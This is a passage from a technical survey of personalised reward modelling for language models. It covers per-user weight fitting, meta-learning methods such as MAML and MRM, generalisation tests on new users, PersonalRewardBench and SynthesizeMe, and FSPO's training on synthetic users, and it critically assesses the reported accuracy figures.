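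Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title and report that the method also tolerates mislabelled examples. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The preprint suggests that it works best for narrow, well-defined standards such as safety, because a few examples can't represent a field as varied as mathematics. One person's preferences may also be too varied for a few examples to represent, and the experiments didn't include individual users.

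## Adapting to a user by gradient steps or regression

Methods in this group treat a user's comparisons as training data and change some weights for each user, whereas encoders and prompt-based models keep their weights fixed and take the comparisons as input. A handful of comparisons isn't enough to train a whole network, so these methods first use other people's data to learn shared features, a good starting point for the weights, or both.

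### Fitting one user's weights

Suppose a shared network gives each response K scores, φ₁ to φ_K, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + … + w_Kφ_K(A).

The scoring functions are the same for everyone, and only the weights w belong to the user. For one comparison, let d be the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's. The Bradley–Terry probability of the user's choice is p = σ(w · d), where w · d multiplies each weight by the matching difference and adds the results. A gradient step on the loss −log p replaces w with

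w + α(1 − p)d,

where the learning rate α controls the size of the step.

Let the weights be (0.5, 0.5) and the difference (1, −1). The two terms cancel, so p is 0.5. With α = 1, the step adds 0.5 × (1, −1) and the weights become (1, 0). The predicted probability of the user's choice is now 0.73, and a second step on the same comparison would raise it to 0.82.

The weights added up to 1 before the step and still do. A comparison moves the weights only along its own difference, so this one gives no information about their sum. For a new pair with a difference of (1, 1), the prediction is 0.73 before and after the step. Whatever a user's comparisons leave undetermined comes from the starting weights.

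### Reward features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learned the scoring functions from raters' comparisons. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, with several outputs, one for each reward feature. Training updates the network and a separate weight vector for each rater. To adapt to a new user, they keep the network fixed and fit only a new weight vector. PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) and low-rank reward modelling (LoRe; Bose and colleagues, 2025) have the same form.

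Fitting the new weight vector is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. But with 32 features and 10 comparisons, many weight vectors normally predict all 10 choices correctly, so the result depends on where the fit starts and when it stops.

The main experiments used simulated users with 13 simple criteria, such as a response's length or its proportion of adverbs. Each user liked or disliked each criterion, which gives 8,192 possible users, and the chance of liking any one criterion was usually 70%. The network wasn't given the criteria and had to learn its own features from the choices of 60 raters. The table gives the accuracy of a 32-feature model for 500 new users.

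| Comparisons from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

A shared reward scored 62.6%, better than the personal model with five or fewer comparisons. Five choices have only 32 possible outcomes, far too few to identify one of 8,192 users. Starting from the raters' average weights should help, because the model would then begin near the shared reward's accuracy. The jump between five and ten comparisons is surprisingly large, so it is uncertain exactly where the personal model overtakes the shared one.

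These users never make mistakes, so a model with the right features and weights would score 100%. The slow gains after 30 comparisons suggest that the learned features miss some of what the users care about.

Training the features with separate weights for each rater matters. When Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, accuracy with ten comparisons was 62.9%, almost the same as with the shared reward. The ordinary model had 1,024 features, but nothing in its training favored keeping features that people disagree about.

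Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten of the user's comparisons in their prompts, predicted the user's preferences about as well as chance. Neither model was trained for this task, so the result is weak evidence about prompt-based reward models in general. Reward features scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5% in a test on four types of UltraFeedback user, all of which had appeared in training.

Another experiment used existing reward models as users in place of the simulated criteria, holding out one at a time as the new user. With 50 comparisons, reward features matched or beat a shared reward in most cases. A further experiment replaced the fixed response pairs with up to 40 generated responses, and the personal and shared reward models each picked the best one. The simulated users preferred the personal model's pick more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

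### More raters or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues also studied how the amount of training data limits the error. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss differs from the true average loss by at most

(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

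V_within is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users. V_between is the variance across users of each user's average loss. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the V_within term, while adding raters reduces the whole bound.

For example, let δ be 0.05, V_within 0.04 and V_between 0.01. With 100 raters and 10 comparisons each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042, but 1,000 raters with one comparison each would lower it to 0.020. In the experiments, accuracy on new users did rise as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100.

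For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest with one comparison per rater. That is too few to train a personal reward model, which needs several comparisons from each rater. The bound describes how well the training loss estimates the true loss, and that estimate can be accurate even when the loss is high.

A second bound applies to choosing the best model from a set, and it grows with the logarithm of the set's size. Personal models form a larger set than shared ones, so if all users agree, personal models need more data and have no advantage.

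### Learning the starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, trains the starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a new task work well. Each training user's comparisons form a support set and a query set, which correspond to the context and target comparisons of an encoder. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and adapts them to user i:

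θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; supportᵢ).

The outer loop measures the adapted weights on comparisons they haven't been fitted to, then moves the starting point to reduce that loss:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L(θᵢ; queryᵢ).

Here β is the outer learning rate. Changing θ also changes every θᵢ, so the exact outer gradient involves second derivatives. A first-order version leaves them out and takes less compute. Unlike training on pooled comparisons, which finds weights that predict well without adaptation, MAML finds weights that predict well after it.

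If the outer loop also trains the features, it can control how far one comparison moves a prediction. For example, with a single weight that starts at 0 and α = 1, one choice with a feature difference of 1 raises the weight to 0.5 and the predicted probability of the same choice on a similar pair to 0.62. If the network doubles the feature, the weight becomes 1 and the reward difference 2, so the probability is 0.88.

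Hejna and Sadigh used MAML for robot rewards in 2022. They adapted the whole reward network. Each time new comparisons arrived, they reset it to the meta-learned weights and fitted it to all the comparisons again. A version that kept training from its current weights did worse. The resets prevent the first few answers from having a lasting influence on the fit.

In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted a robot's policy without gradient steps. They drew a pool of candidate task representations, used each to predict the person's answers, and kept the one with the fewest wrong predictions. A mistaken answer adds only one error to the right candidate's count, so it can still be chosen.

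### Meta Reward Modeling

In January 2026, *One Adapts to Any* combined MAML with the weighted sum of shared scores in a method called Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). The scores come from base reward functions, which take embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model. The inner loop starts from a learned initial weighting and changes only the user's weights. The outer loop trains that initial weighting and the base reward functions.

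The main version has only two base functions, so a user's profile is two weights. Doubling both weights doubles every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the weights are positive, only their ratio affects which response gets the higher reward.

MRM also gives more influence to users who are hard to fit. In each batch, it sets a threshold τ at the median query loss and multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/0.5). If two users have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.6 and the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60.

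A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes or chooses inconsistently. Someone who picks at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 under any model, so this objective would keep giving that person extra weight even though there is nothing to learn from their choices.

The researchers tested MRM on PRISM, with 1,287 users, and on Reddit TLDR, where 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. On Reddit TLDR, training used 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 people, and each new user supplied 50. The table gives accuracy on new users.

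| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM, original embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The paper's headline gains over the best alternative come from the last row, but most of the other methods used the original embeddings. With those embeddings, MRM beat the shared reward by 0.7 to 1.3 points and the best alternative by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The best alternative on PRISM, at 64.5%, was a fine-tuned version of Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe, which puts a written description of the user in the prompt.

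LoRe was less accurate than a shared reward on PRISM, where each user has only about six conversations, but slightly more accurate on Reddit TLDR. In an experiment that varied the number of comparisons from each new user, all the methods improved with more data, but LoRe's gains became noticeable only with larger sets, which fits its results on the two datasets. MRM was the most accurate throughout, especially with very few comparisons.

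Ablations of MRM show that its learned initialisation improves accuracy. The full method reached 64.9% on new PRISM users, compared with 63.1% when each user's weights were trained independently and 63.8% when a single network that MAML updated as a whole replaced the weighted sum. Both versions were less accurate than the shared reward, so personalisation reduced accuracy unless the method limited and initialised the personal weights well. Removing the emphasis on hard users lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

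It is less clear how much of MRM's gain comes from personalisation. With a single base function, a positive weight changes the size of the rewards but not their order, so everyone gets the same ranking. Going from one base function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more didn't help. According to the paper, the inner loop on PRISM takes a single step with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so each weight would change by only about 0.001. The outer loop could compensate by making the base functions' scores very large. Testing the initial weighting without any adaptation would show how much personalisation contributes, but the main results don't include that test.

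The results for the worst-served users are also hard to interpret, because small test sets can produce low figures by chance. Among new PRISM users, MRM averaged 37.9% on the tenth with the lowest accuracy, which is worse than guessing. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 37%. Emphasising hard users raised MRM's figure by 0.7 points, from 37.2%.

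### Languages as tasks

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, applied MAML to languages instead of users. They trained on comparisons in four languages, then adapted to another with only 100 comparisons. They trained one of their baselines on the same four languages without the inner loop. Comparing against it separates the effect of meta-learning from the effect of more data, which the comparison of MRM with other methods doesn't do.

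The table shows results for a small language model trained with the adapted reward model. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which its response beat that of the original, untrained model.

| New language | 100 comparisons alone | Pooled training first | MAML first |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1% | 64.6% | 66.2% |
| Catalan | 50.0% | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Romanian | 60.3% | 63.4% | 85.2% |
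| Arabic | 50.7% | 59.3% | 76.9% |
| Slovak | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Indonesian | 48.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% |

MAML's advantage over pooled training was large in three languages and small in the others. This advantage can't be attributed to the reward models alone, because the MAML version also used meta-learning in an earlier stage that taught the language model to follow instructions. Other reward models judged the responses, and the model used for comparison was weak. In one published example, the original model answered a Romanian prompt in English. The version that Lin and colleagues trained with MAML and DPO replied mostly in Romanian, but with malformed phrases and repetition.

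MAML's advantage over pooled training can disappear with more adaptation data. In experiments with DPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, MAML beat pooled training in French, Catalan and Romanian after adaptation to 8,000 comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, pooled training was ahead by two to three points in all three languages. With the smaller model, MAML was still ahead at 40,000.

Lin and colleagues also proved that, for linear rewards and under conditions on the data, MAML gets close to the best possible starting point. The error bound is proportional to the inner learning rate and to how much the tasks' gradients differ. For DPO, they guarantee faster adaptation than pooled training only when the tasks' best solutions are arranged in certain ways.

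Languages are easier to treat as tasks than people are, because there are few of them and each can supply thousands of comparisons. A poor result in a new language may also reflect the model's difficulty reading or writing it, a problem that doesn't arise when two English speakers disagree about style.

### How these methods compare with encoders

Fitting a few weights takes little more computation than running an encoder, because most of the computation in both goes to processing the text of the user's comparisons. After that step, Barreto and colleagues used about 384 updates per user to fit 32 weights. Storing the result takes 32 numbers, or two for MRM, compared with 256 for NP-BTL. Adapting a larger part of the network takes much more time and memory. Lin and colleagues needed 15 minutes and up to 115 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor to adapt a 7-billion-parameter reward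 model to 100 comparisons, which is reasonable for adapting to a language but not to every user of a chatbot.

An encoder can learn a more flexible response to one or two comparisons than a gradient step allows. In the earlier example of users who choose against their preference 10% of the time, the correct probability of another brief choice is 0.82 after one such choice, 0.89 after two and 0.90 after three. Suppose MAML takes one step from a weight of 0 and has scaled the feature to give 0.82 after the first choice. If the loss sums over the comparisons, the step is twice as large after two choices and three times as large after three, so the predictions become 0.95 and 0.99. If the loss averages them, the prediction stays at 0.82. An encoder trained on sets of different sizes can learn the correct probabilities, although NP-BTL's results show that it may not learn them fully.

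Regression has the advantage when a user supplies many comparisons. If the user's preferences are stable, the fitted weights approach the best ones for the available features, however many comparisons the training users supplied. An encoder trained on at most ten comparisons per user isn't guaranteed to do the same when given a hundred. Regression also weights all comparisons equally, so their order doesn't matter if the fit runs to the optimum or uses every comparison in each step.

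Users outside the training population are easier to represent if the weights can take any value. Suppose some training users have weights of (1, 0) and others (0, 1). A new user who likes the first feature and dislikes the second has weights such as (1, −1), which regression can find even though no training user had them. LoRe can't represent this user because it requires weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. If all its base functions score response A higher than response B, it must predict that every user prefers A.

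Barreto and colleagues tested a milder change by drawing the raters and the new users from populations that differed in how often people liked each criterion. Both models lost accuracy, but the shared reward lost much more. But the new users still cared about the same 13 criteria as the raters. If someone wants humour and the learned features don't measure it, no choice of weights can express that preference, however many comparisons the person makes.

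## How well the models predict new users

Researchers use "generalisation" for four different tests of a conditional reward model. A model can pass one and fail the others, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which test produced it.

### Four kinds of generalisation

In the known-user test, the model predicts new comparisons by a person whose other comparisons were in the training data. It can partly succeed by matching the person to their training data. In the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues, a user's own history helped much more for people seen in training than for new people.

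In the known-type test, the new user has the same reward function as somebody in the training data, so the model only has to identify which training users the new user resembles.

The new-mixture test uses people who care about the same qualities as the training users but weigh them differently. Suppose some training users care only about helpfulness and others only about honesty, and a new user gives both equal weight. If response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and B scores 4 for both, the new user prefers B, as an honesty user would. If A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and B scores 3 for both, the new user prefers A, as a helpfulness user would. A model that can only assign people to one of the two types will get one of these preferences wrong.

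In the new-preference test, users care about something that no training user cared about, or come from a different population. The Bayesian argument for meta-learning doesn't guarantee good predictions for these users. VPL did worse than guessing when Kalra and colleagues left one kind of simulated user out of training on a robot task.

For simulated users who follow fixed rules, the known-user and known-type tests are the same, because two users with the same rule are identical. Researchers can't observe a real person's reward function, so they can't tell whether a new person is a known type or a new mixture. They can only keep all of that person's comparisons out of training and measure how well the model predicts the person's preferences.

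### VPL and NP-BTL on simulated users

VPL's published accuracy on language data comes from the known-type test. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on UltraFeedback comparisons from simulated users, each of whom always chose between responses according to one of the dataset's quality scores. The GPT-2 figures are averages of three runs, and the Llama figures come from a single run.

| Language model and users | Shared reward | VPL |
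|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, two types | 47.2% | 76.4% |

Distributional preference learning, which models the spread of opinion but not the individual, did no better than the shared reward.

Two features of the data make this test easier than it looks. The researchers kept only pairs on which the user types disagree, so with two types a single answer identifies the user's type, and VPL received eight. The contexts also came from a small fixed pool, with only 16 pairs for Llama-2-7B, so an encoder could learn which answer each type gives to each pair without learning what makes a response honest. The results therefore show that the decoder can score unfamiliar responses once it has a good z, but not that the encoder can infer a good z from unfamiliar comparisons.

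If eight answers are enough to identify a user's type, most of VPL's remaining errors with two user types probably come from misjudging which response is more helpful, rather than from misidentifying the user.

Kobalczyk and colleagues ran a comparison that separates these two sources of error. Alongside NP-BTL, they trained one ordinary reward model only on choices by helpfulness users and another only on choices by honesty users. Because the users were already sorted for these dedicated models, their accuracy is a practical ceiling. With ten context comparisons, NP-BTL nearly matched both of them, while the shared reward averaged 50%, so having to infer the user's type reduced NP-BTL's accuracy very little. The comparison also drew its contexts from the wider dataset instead of a short fixed list, which makes it better evidence that an encoder can interpret new comparisons, although every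 pair in this test was disputed too.

New users are harder to predict when there are more user types. VPL's lead over the shared reward fell from 25 points with two types to 8 with four. The types disagree on every pair in the four-type data, but sometimes three would choose A and only one would choose B, so a choice of A rules out only one type. Prediction was similarly difficult for NP-BTL when the researchers added truthfulness users, whose choices often match those of honesty users.

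NP-BTL has also passed an easy version of the new-mixture test, with users who combine helpfulness and honesty in varying proportions. This version was easy because the training data included weights very similar to each new user's, though perhaps not identical. A harder version would exclude a range of weights from training, such as all users who weight helpfulness between 0.4 and 0.6. The experiment by Barreto and colleagues with 13 criteria comes closer to this, because its raters can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

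Later work has not reliably reproduced VPL's advantage. When other researchers reran it in 2026 with different language models and versions of the data, it often did no better than a shared reward, in some cases because z had collapsed.

### A benchmark of real people

Tests with simulated users don't show whether real people's choices contain enough consistent, personal information to be worth learning. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench in 2025 to test this with comparisons from two existing collections. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous language models and choose the better answer. PRISM recruited people from many countries for five or six conversations each, with an emphasis on values and controversial subjects.

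Most of the original data was unsuitable, so the researchers filtered it in three stages.

| Comparisons remaining (people) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| People with at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions suited to personalisation | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which language models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

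In the second stage, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions that left no room for reasonable disagreement, such as a request to sort some numbers. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time, so some unsuitable questions will have got through. In the last stage, five language models each judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. In those pairs, either one answer was obviously better or the person may have clicked the wrong one.

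The last filter resembles the one for VPL's simulated data but is much weaker. Poddar and colleagues knew exactly which pairs their users disagreed about, whereas disagreement between language models may only mean that two responses are about equally good.

The median person has 7 comparisons in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. The model can learn less about someone from those 22 than from 22 independent comparisons. PRISM users rated several responses at a time, and the benchmark makes a comparison from every pair of responses in a set, except pairs with nearly equal ratings. Four responses can produce six comparisons, all about the same question.

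After the first filter, the researchers chose half of the people for testing. Later filters left 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. The first 70% of each person's comparisons are the context, and the last 30% are the targets. The median Chatbot Arena user supplies about five context comparisons and two targets. This test is harder than the known-user test because the people are new, but they come from the same population as the training users.

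### Describing a person in words

The benchmark appeared in the same paper as SynthesizeMe, a method that turns a person's comparisons into a written prompt for a language model. The language model then acts as the reward model. SynthesizeMe builds the prompt in three steps:

1. The language model reads some of the person's comparisons, without being told the choices, then guesses each choice and explains its guess. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It does this for ten random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps to predict a few comparisons it has put aside.
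2. The language model summarises the surviving explanations in a short description of the person.
3. With this description in its prompt, the model repeats the guessing, and SynthesizeMe selects the most useful comparisons to include as examples.

The method needs no training for each person, and it produces a description that anybody can read, such as "This person likes structured answers with practical advice."

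The selection steps use a held-out set of about a fifth of each person's comparisons, which is only one or two for the median Chatbot Arena user. If there is only one comparison, about five of ten candidates with no predictive ability would predict it correctly by luck.

Ryan and colleagues compared the descriptions with PRISM users' own one- or two-sentence statements of what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each description strongly matched a statement. Of the descriptions written by a 70-billion-parameter model, 56.1% matched the right person's statement, but 46–47% matched a random person's. Most of the matches therefore probably reflect wishes that many people share, such as clear and accurate answers.

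### Results on PersonalRewardBench

The table gives accuracy on new users, with 95% confidence intervals, for language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. PAL, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, represents each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no user information | 54.2 ± 4.1% | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 51.7 ± 1.3% | 52.8 ± 1.2% |
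| Prompted model with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 ± 4.1% | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 52.1 ± 1.3% | 55.2 ± 1.3% |
| GPO | 53.9 ± 4.1% | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 55.3 ± 1.3% | 56.5 ± 1.2% |
| VPL | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 58.2 ± 1.8% |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 5.6% | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 56.8 ± 1.8% | 54.2 ± 1.7% |
| Shared reward | 69.0 ± 5.3% | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 61.7 ± 1.7% | 64.3 ± 1.7% |
| Shared reward with SynthesizeMe's description | 69.0 ± 5.5% | 67.3 ± 5.5% | 61.5 ± 1.8% | 63.1 ± 1.7% |

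The shared reward beat VPL, GPO and PAL on both datasets. The Chatbot Arena results are too uncertain to rank those three. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 comparisons, or about three per person. The intervals for GPO and the prompted models are narrower, apparently because the researchers scored each pair in both orders and counted the two results separately. That doubles the judgements without adding people, so their intervals should probably be wider.

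The largest model shows most clearly that a person's comparisons help. Without user information, this prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% on PRISM and 56.7% on Chatbot Arena. Selected examples of the person's choices raised the PRISM score to 57.8%, and SynthesizeMe raised the Chatbot Arena score to 62.0%. Ryan and colleagues found that examples mattered more than descriptions, and the best prompt included examples in nearly every setting. They also conclude that a person's past choices are more useful than demographic details. That holds for the two larger models, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on PRISM with demographic details and 52.2% with the best version of SynthesizeMe.

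Personalisation can help less when the general judge is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Chatbot Arena without user information, and SynthesizeMe lowered this to 66.4%. On PRISM, SynthesizeMe raised Gemini's accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8%. These results are from single runs, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on Chatbot Arena's public data.

### An unequal comparison

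The shared reward had far more training data than the personal reward models, so its large lead doesn't show that personal models are worse. The researchers trained it on the unfiltered collections, including the test users' context comparisons, which gave it about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. They trained VPL, GPO and PAL on the filtered data because these models need several comparisons from each person. Filtering left 23 training users in Chatbot Arena. At the dataset's average of about ten comparisons per user, that is roughly 235 comparisons, about a hundredth of what the shared reward had.

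By the same calculation, the personal models had about 6,500 comparisons on PRISM, a seventh as many as the shared reward. VPL trailed the shared reward by 12 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3 to 6 on PRISM, as we would expect if the amount of data explains much of the gap.

*One Adapts to Any* compared the methods on PRISM with more similar data. VPL's deficit nearly disappeared, but VPL did not outperform a shared reward.

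Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions to the shared reward model, which has already learned what people on a platform generally like, changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points across the three model sizes and two datasets. All of these changes are within the margin of error, so any benefit from the descriptions is too small for this benchmark to detect.

### Why the gains shrink

VPL gained 25 points over a shared reward with simulated users but nothing with real ones. A simple calculation shows how several ordinary features of real data can together reduce the gain by this much.

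Suppose people split evenly on a proportion c of pairs and agree on the rest. Everyone chooses against their own preference with probability e. A personal model puts a person on the right side of a disputed pair with probability q, and both models judge the text perfectly. On pairs where people agree, the two models have the same accuracy. On disputed pairs, the shared reward is right half the time, and the personal model is right with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. The personal model's overall advantage is therefore

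gain = c · (2q − 1) · (1 − 2e) / 2.

The factors multiply, so moderate problems with each one leave very little. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Disputed pairs (c) | Right side identified (q) | Mistaken choices (e) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 points |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 15 points |
| 30% | 100% | 20% | 9 points |
| 30% | 70% | 20% | 3.6 points |

The first row describes the filtered UltraFeedback data with two types. Real people are probably closer to the last row.

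Chatbot Arena users agree with each other more to begin with. The shared reward predicted 68–71% of their choices, even though the filter had removed every pair with an obvious answer. Real disagreement, user mistakes and model mistakes together account for the remaining 30% or so.

It is unclear how much of this is noise, because Ryan and colleagues don't measure how consistently each person chooses. An unpaid website user comparing two long answers may not read both carefully. If someone would choose differently between the same two answers tomorrow, no reward model can predict both choices.

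Even a careful choice can be hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't record whether the user preferred a response for its content or its style. Simulated users avoid part of this problem because each type has only one reason for every choice, whereas a real person may choose by length in one comparison and by accuracy in the next. If a simulated user who chooses by helpfulness picks the shorter of two responses, the next few choices will show that length wasn't the reason.

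Five context comparisons provide little evidence to resolve this. If 30% of pairs are disputed, five comparisons include 1.5 disputed pairs on average, and some of the choices may be mistakes. More comparisons seem to help. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe with the largest model gained about 0.8 points for each extra comparison between 2 and 15. But each figure includes only people who had supplied at least that many comparisons, so the figures for higher counts describe heavier users, who may be easier to predict.

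On PRISM, extra comparisons didn't help in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because PRISM users had only five or six conversations, so more comparisons usually meant more turns on the same topic. The benchmark's chronological split adds to the problem, because it takes the targets from a person's last conversations and the context from earlier ones. A person's choices in a conversation about religion may reveal little about which holiday advice they would like. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, helpfulness and honesty scores apply to every prompt, so a simulated user's preference carries over to any topic.

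In 2024, Poddar and colleagues identified the lack of large, realistic preference datasets as a main limitation of their work. PersonalRewardBench only partly addresses this. According to its paper, people typically supplied fewer than 25 comparisons, while a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with each customer.

### Training on invented people

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation) addresses the shortage of data by training on synthetic users and then testing on real ones. The researchers compare this to robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. They made more than a million comparisons for three tasks: writing reviews, explaining things to people with different levels of education, and answering general questions. The human study used the last task, called Roleplay.

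Roleplay uses 1,500 user descriptions, 30 for each combination of age, gender and location. GPT-4o generated questions that anyone might ask, such as how to learn to cook, and questions tied to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.

The responses to each question had to differ in ways that people might care about. Sampling a language model several times gave near-copies, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers therefore asked the model to list different viewpoints on the question and then write a response from each. For the cooking question, one viewpoint might be that online videos are best, and another that an evening class is. This lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several language models lowered it to 0.71.

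The synthetic users also had to be consistent. If a user's short description didn't mention food, a model labelling the comparisons could choose a vegan recipe for that user once and a steakhouse the next time. When a description didn't settle a comparison, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to justify the choice. The researchers then relabelled all of the user's comparisons with the finished description. This reduced the average entropy of repeated labels from 0.64 nats, equivalent to a 66/34 split, to 0.13, equivalent to a 97/3 split.

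They also discarded labels that changed when the two responses swapped places, and generated new data if users disagreed too much. Some overlap between users gives meta-learning a common structure to learn.

### How FSPO learns and adapts

FSPO prompts Llama 3.2 3B with a user's comparisons followed by a new question. Each training step samples a user, a few of their comparisons as context, and others to predict. As in NP-DPO, the language model also serves as the reward model.

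The main version replaces the DPO loss with IPO, a 2023 alternative. Both losses depend on h, the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of this stage, minus the same change for the rejected response. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's loss is the squared distance between h and a fixed target, so it rises once h passes the target. The target is 100 at the paper's recommended setting.

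In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. To train this step, the researchers compare pairs of descriptions the model has written and reward the one closer in meaning to the synthetic user's true description.

The table gives results for new Roleplay users and new questions. GPT-4o read each user's true description and judged how often that user would prefer the method's response to the original Llama model's.

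| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO without user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

FSPO scored 32.6 points above an even split, while IPO without user information scored 22.4 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on what synthetic users generally liked. Personalisation added about ten points, or eighteen with the written description. VPL again did worse than a method shared across all users.

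FSPO also needed more than four comparisons to outperform shared training. Its win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

These users were new, but they came from the same generator as the training users, so Roleplay is closest to a new-mixture test. The review task tests new mixtures more deliberately. Its training users differed in how positive or how long their reviews were, and the test included combinations absent from the training data, such as short and negative. FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the users it had trained on and 73.6% for the new combinations. With written descriptions, the rates were 92.3% and 84.6%. The model could combine preferences it had learned separately, but with a win rate about seven or eight percentage points lower.

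### The human study

The researchers then tested the Roleplay model on 50 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person compared nine pairs of responses, which became the model's context. For 11 more questions, they chose between FSPO's response and a baseline's. The researchers kept the responses similar in length, removed formatting, matched the number of viewpoints in each pair and randomised the order.

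Participants preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the varied synthetic responses 72.3% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of about 6 in a billion, but this comes from a binomial test that treats every choice as independent, and each person made several. Even so, the result is far enough from 50% that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

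This experiment is the most direct test in this section on a new population. A model trained only on synthetic users wrote answers that real people preferred. However, the questions favored the method, because they were requests for everyday recommendations and the researchers selected them using the same traits (age, gender and region) that they had used to create the synthetic users.

The human study doesn't show whether people preferred FSPO's answers because they were personalized. Neither baseline had received preference training on the synthetic comparisons, and this training might improve answers even without personalization. In the synthetic test, a model trained with IPO without user information beat the original model 72.4% of the time, so general improvements might explain much of FSPO's 68.2% win rate in the human study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o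 judged the synthetic test and people judged the other. The human study needed the IPO model as a third baseline to separate the effect of personalization from that of general improvements.

As with PReF, an even better check would be to show participants a response written for somebody else. This would have been easy because the researchers generated responses in advance for all 512 possible sets of choices in the nine comparisons. They could have shown each person the response for their own choices next to the response for the opposite choices.

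An appendix to the paper also reports that FSPO, used as a reward model on PRISM, predicted 82.8% of real people's held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for IPO without user information. If this is right, it far exceeds the 65% or less that the other personalized methods achieved on PRISM. But the appendix doesn't explain how each person's comparisons were divided into context and targets. This matters a great deal because PRISM users rated several responses to the same prompt. If the context shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, a model can predict that they preferred A to C without learning anything that applies to other questions. A replication would need to take context and target comparisons from different conversations.
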